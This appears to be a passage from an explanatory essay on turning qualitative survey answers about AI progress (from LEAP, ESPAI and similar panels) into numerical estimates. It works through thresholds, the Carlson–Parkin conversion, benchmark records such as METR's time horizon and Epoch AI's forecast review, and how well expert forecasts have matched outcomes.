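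### Can repeated answers reveal a person's thresholds?

Unlike a one-off survey, LEAP can track how the same people's forecasts change. The institute has repeated a question that compares AI's impact by 2040 with that of past technologies, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose in about nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

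Some participants changed their answers substantially in each direction, which the averages don't show. The institute reports that 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. Two answers per person aren't enough to tell how much of this was carelessness. A third would help, because people who really changed their minds should stay near their second answer, while those who made a mistake the second time should return to their first.

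However, repetition alone can't reveal panelists' thresholds, because a panelist who always gives high ratings may expect a lot from AI or may just use high ratings freely. The scenario question is also limited because panelists predict other people's choices without giving their own.

The institute could learn much more by asking each year which scenario best matches AI *today*, because everyone would then be judging the same systems. If a panelist switches from "slow" to "moderate" between 2027 and 2028 and her standards haven't changed, her threshold between those scenarios lies somewhere between the AI of those two years. But the institute would still learn little about her weights from one vote a year through 2030. Even with just three areas of AI, she has two independent weights and two thresholds, and each vote only narrows the possible combinations.

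A faster method would be to use invented cases. LEAP could show every panelist a dozen short profiles of AI in 2030, such as one with brilliant research but clumsy robots, and ask which scenario each profile most resembles. Like anchoring vignettes, the profiles would give everyone the same cases to judge. Researchers could use the answers to estimate each panelist's weights and thresholds roughly, and those of experts and the public as groups more accurately. Repeating the exercise in 2030, before anyone used the panel's votes to decide how fast AI had progressed, would show whether the panel's standards had shifted.

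## Is AI progress speeding up? A trial conversion of a faster/same/slower question

Economists built their conversions for questions about whether prices or output would rise, stay the same or fall. The closest AI equivalent is a question about whether progress is getting faster or slower. ESPAI has included a version of this question in every published wave. Each researcher names the area of AI they have worked in longest, divides their time there into two halves, and is asked in which half progress was faster. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the possible answers as the first half, the second half, or "about the same".

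The shares in the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with "about the same" calculated as the remainder. The table also shows a Carlson–Parkin conversion of these shares.

| Wave | Second half faster | About the same | First half faster | Balance | Mean speed-up | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 23% | 10% | 57 | 2.05λ | 2.38λ |
| 2022 | 56% | 26% | 18% | 38 | 1.40λ | 2.62λ |
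| 2023 | 60% | 23% | 17% | 43 | 1.72λ | 2.85λ |

Most researchers in each wave thought progress had sped up. The conversion can't show by how much without a value for λ, here the percentage change in pace at which a researcher stops answering "about the same". No one appears to have published such a conversion for an AI survey, using either the Carlson–Parkin method or the regression approach.

ESPAI also asks researchers which rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and again offers slower, current and faster speeds. AI Impacts reports that in 2023, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose a faster one. But these answers are preferences, which can't turn out to be right or wrong, so we couldn't use a record of outcomes to set a numerical scale for them.

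### A trial with invented shares

Suppose a pollster asks AI researchers whether progress over the next year will be faster than, the same as or slower than over the past year. 60% answer "faster", 30% "the same" and 10% "slower". On a normal curve, the upper threshold is then 0.25 standard deviations below the mean and the lower one is 1.28 below it, so:

mean = λ × (−1.28 − 0.25) / (−1.28 + 0.25) = 1.49λ

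spread = 2λ / (−0.25 + 1.28) = 1.95λ

| λ | Average expected speed-up | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 19% |
| 25% | 37% | 49% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% |

The survey answers fit the first and last rows equally well, though researchers expect a slightly better year in the first and expect the pace to roughly double in the last.

Asymmetric thresholds widen the range further. Researchers who have watched AI progress speed up for years may treat some acceleration as normal and answer "faster" only when they expect more than that. If this doubles the upper threshold and leaves the lower one unchanged, the mean rises from 1.49λ to 2.74λ. With λ at 10%, the same answers then imply a speed-up of 27% instead of 15%.

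The normal curve also gives implausible results when λ is large. With λ at 50%, it implies that about 4% of researchers expect the pace to fall by more than 100%, which would mean that AI gets worse. An analyst can avoid this by working with ratios. If researchers answer "faster" above 1.5 times the current pace and "slower" below two-thirds of it, the median expectation is 1.5^1.49, or 1.83 times the current pace. With a threshold of 1.1 times, the ratio version gives a median expected increase of 15%, the same as before.

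### Careers of different lengths

In ESPAI's real question, each researcher also compares different years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so each half of that time was two and a half years. Suppose the pace of progress has risen by 10% a year for decades. Someone with a five-year career will have seen progress 27% faster in the second half than in the first, and someone with a twenty-year career will have seen it 159% faster. If both have a threshold of 50%, the newcomer answers "about the same" and the veteran answers "second half", although they agree on the facts. Their different answers would widen the converted spread as if they disagreed, and the converted mean would change whenever the mix of newcomers and veterans did.

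The same researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it, and these estimates might help to set λ. Suppose that in one area, people who joined ten years ago answer 50% and people who joined five years ago answer 40%. If the area stood at 0 ten years ago and human level is 100, it now stands at 50. Five years ago it must have stood at about 17, because (50 − 17) / (100 − 17) is about 40%. It therefore covered 17 points in the first five years and 33 in the next five, so its pace doubled. An analyst could choose the λ that converts the ten-year group's verbal answers to the same doubling.

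This method needs no outside record, but small errors in the estimates change the result a lot. If the five-year group had answered 35% instead of 40%, the pace would have risen to only 1.17 times its earlier level, and if they had answered 45%, to 4.5 times. Such guesses about human-level performance could easily be off by five points.

### Looking for a record of AI progress

Carlson and Parkin used official inflation figures to set λ. The nearest equivalent for AI may be METR's time horizon, which is how long people need for the software tasks that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the horizon in METR's original plot doubled every four months.

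Whether progress counts as speeding up depends on the unit. A horizon of one hour that doubles every four months reaches 8 hours after one year and 64 hours after two. Progress was equally fast in both years if we count doublings, but eight times as fast in the second year if we count hours, because the yearly gain rose from 7 hours to 56. If the invented survey had covered that second year and its respondents were right on average, λ would be zero when counting doublings and about 470% when counting hours.

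Neither unit necessarily matches how hard the tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the horizon rose from 3 minutes to 30 in one year and from 30 minutes to 5 hours in the next, METR's plot would show a steady pace, but progress measured by difficulty would have accelerated.

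Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index covers more than software, but its points have no natural meaning. Adding a constant to every score, or doubling them all, wouldn't change the ratio of one year's gain to the previous year's, but stretching the top of the scale would. Benchmark scores alone don't fully determine how far apart the top models should be.

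Benchmark scores may also improve at a different rate from AI's usefulness at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap wouldn't affect measurements of acceleration, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly than the benchmark extrapolations. An analyst would therefore get a different λ from each series.

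METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America reports that AI systems did less well on those that required judgment. When METR asked the systems to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Adding such tasks makes the measure more realistic but makes this year's pace harder to compare with that of earlier years.

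Even a perfect series would give the right λ only if respondents had that series in mind when they answered. Manufacturers who report rising output know what output is, but ESPAI asks researchers about their own areas, and a specialist in robotics or computer vision has little reason to think about the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In another part of the 2016 survey, AI Impacts called progress in AI capabilities "an imprecise concept" and asked researchers to answer using their own natural understanding of it. This instruction is sensible, but it means that no single outcome series matches all the answers.

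Newsroom America also reports a recent estimate that is at least in the right unit. A heavily redacted METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If the 60/30/10 answers referred to a doubling and were right on average, λ would be 67%. A researcher who expected progress to run at 1.5 times its current pace would then answer "the same", which is hard to believe. It would be more plausible that the researchers had underestimated the speed-up or were thinking of something broader than one company.

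### Have experts been right on average?

The unbiasedness assumption also requires accurate expectations. Forecasts of AI benchmarks can test this because they have numerical answers and fixed deadlines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The last column shows the actual gain divided by the gain the median forecaster expected.

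| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain / expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

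Suppose these people had answered in words, and an analyst set λ by assuming they were right on average. For Cybench, λ would be 74% too large, because the analyst would assume they had expected a gain that in fact surprised them. For SWE-Bench Verified, it would be 22% too small. Across the five benchmarks, λ would be about 19% too large on average, or 15% if the analyst started from the higher scores that OpenAI's o3 achieved around the time of the survey. An average error of that size would be tolerable for a rough conversion, but the analyst couldn't know in advance which benchmark resembled "AI progress" as respondents understood it.

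Outside the benchmarks, the errors were larger, and forecasts were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

These forecasters were also unusually confident about AI. Most came from the audience of AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The experts in LEAP have been more cautious, and AI has quickly overtaken some of their forecasts. Their median forecast for the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the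 survey closed, though later sets may be harder.

In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the median LEAP expert expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. In under three weeks, AI had made 84% of the gain expected for the year. For experts like these, the unbiasedness assumption would produce expectations that are too high.

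### A Millennium Prize problem

LEAP also asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. The median expert gave 20% by 2030, according to a summary by Victoria Bazir, and 60% by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues.

In 2026, Scientific American reported that an internal OpenAI model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Then, on November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that two organizations that support computer-checked mathematics endorsed the proof the next day.

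Other forecasts put such a result later, but their criteria are stricter. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem of this kind within 27 years, "without more input from humans". On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035, but the AI system had to work independently and the solution had to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude's search, so the Riemann proof satisfies LEAP's wording but not ESPAI's. The Navier–Stokes result may satisfy ESPAI's, depending on how much help the model had.

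A single early success doesn't prove that LEAP's 20% was wrong, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. If six of ten independent events with that forecast happened, that would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low, because six or more would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. Few such sets of forecasts exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check forecasters' calibration.

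The resolved forecasts can also mislead. If experts expected a milestone in 2050, we can know its date in 2026 only if it came early. An analyst who looked only at milestones AI has reached would find that experts' predicted dates were nearly always too late, even if just as many milestones will arrive later than predicted. Questions with a fixed deadline avoid this, as long as the analyst also counts those where the milestone wasn't reached in time.

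### Events that happen only once

Inflation surveys get a new outcome every quarter, so forecasters' errors can cancel out. HLMI can arrive only once, so the forecasts from all three published ESPAI waves will be compared with the same event. If it arrives in 2035, the dates they gave for a 50% chance will have been 26, 25 and 12 years too late, and a single unexpected breakthrough could explain all three errors.

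An analyst couldn't use outcomes to set thresholds for words such as "near" and "distant" until HLMI arrived, because until then the only outcomes on record would be years without it. After it arrived, the conversion would be of only historical interest.

An analyst could estimate a scale from events that have already happened, such as some of the 39 narrower tasks in ESPAI. This assumes that people make similar errors about folding laundry, proving theorems and matching humans at everything, and there is some evidence against that. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate in the 2025 forecasts as those who expected it later. Both groups can be good at predicting benchmarks while disagreeing about how closely benchmarks relate to HLMI, so an analyst can't tell from their record on benchmarks whose HLMI dates need correcting.

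### When the pace changes, so may the thresholds

A faster/same/slower question measures a change in speed, so the pace can keep changing even if the answers are the same every year. If 60% answer "faster" and 10% "slower" for five years, the balance stays at 50 while researchers report a speed-up every year. The total speed-up depends on how the thresholds change over that time. The table starts from a pace of 100 and a threshold of 10, and assumes that researchers are right each year.

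| Threshold | Pace after five years |
|---|---|
| Stays at 10 units | 175 |
| Stays at 10% of the current pace | 200 |
| Rises from 10% to 30% of the current pace | 363 |

The second row, which follows the Weber–Fechner law, makes more sense than the first, since a gain of 10 units is much less noticeable when AI is already advancing by 200 a year. The ifo economists' thresholds for inflation grew with the inflation rate, but less than proportionally, which would put the result between the first two rows.

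In the third row, people become harder to impress even in percentage terms. Researchers who have lived through several jumps in AI might come to regard a year with a 20% speed-up as ordinary. Someone reading the balance, or an analyst who kept λ at 10%, would then miss much of the acceleration. For the answers to stay the same, though, disagreement would have to grow along with the threshold and the average speed-up. Thresholds might instead fall, because constant news about AI could make people notice smaller changes. Batchelor estimated that consumers' thresholds were smaller when inflation was higher.

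With a constant λ, the average speed-up that researchers reported in ESPAI was lower in 2023 than in 2016. If λ had instead risen from 20% to 24% between the two waves, the averages would be equal, so even a small drift in λ could explain the decline. The decline could also be real, since many of the 2016 respondents' careers may have spanned the start of the deep learning boom around 2012. ESPAI's answer shares don't favor either explanation.

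### What a pollster could still do

The regression approach would allow "faster" and "slower" to stand for changes of different sizes, but it requires estimating two values, and ESPAI has only three published waves. A monthly panel such as LEAP could collect two dozen waves in two years. But many of them would cover overlapping periods, and the analyst would still have to choose an outcome series.

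Asking researchers for their thresholds, as ifo did, would probably work less well for AI progress than it did for inflation. An economist can answer with an inflation rate, but AI progress has no agreed unit for stating how much faster counts as "faster".

A better option is to ask a random part of the sample for a number as well as a word, in a form that doesn't require a unit. For example, the survey could ask, "At the previous year's pace, how many months would AI have needed to make the progress it made in the past 12 months?" An answer of 18 means a speed-up of 50%, and an answer of 9 means a slowdown of 25%. The average number among people who answer "faster" would give that word a value, as in any matched subsample, and the pollster would need to update that value in every wave. Researchers may still disagree about what progress is, but each would use the same idea of it for both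 answers.

The pollster could instead name a measure, such as METR's time horizon, and ask whether it will double more quickly than in the past year. Everyone would have the same quantity in mind, and METR would eventually publish the outcome. But someone who can answer that question can probably also give a figure in hours, which LEAP already asks for, so no conversion would be needed.
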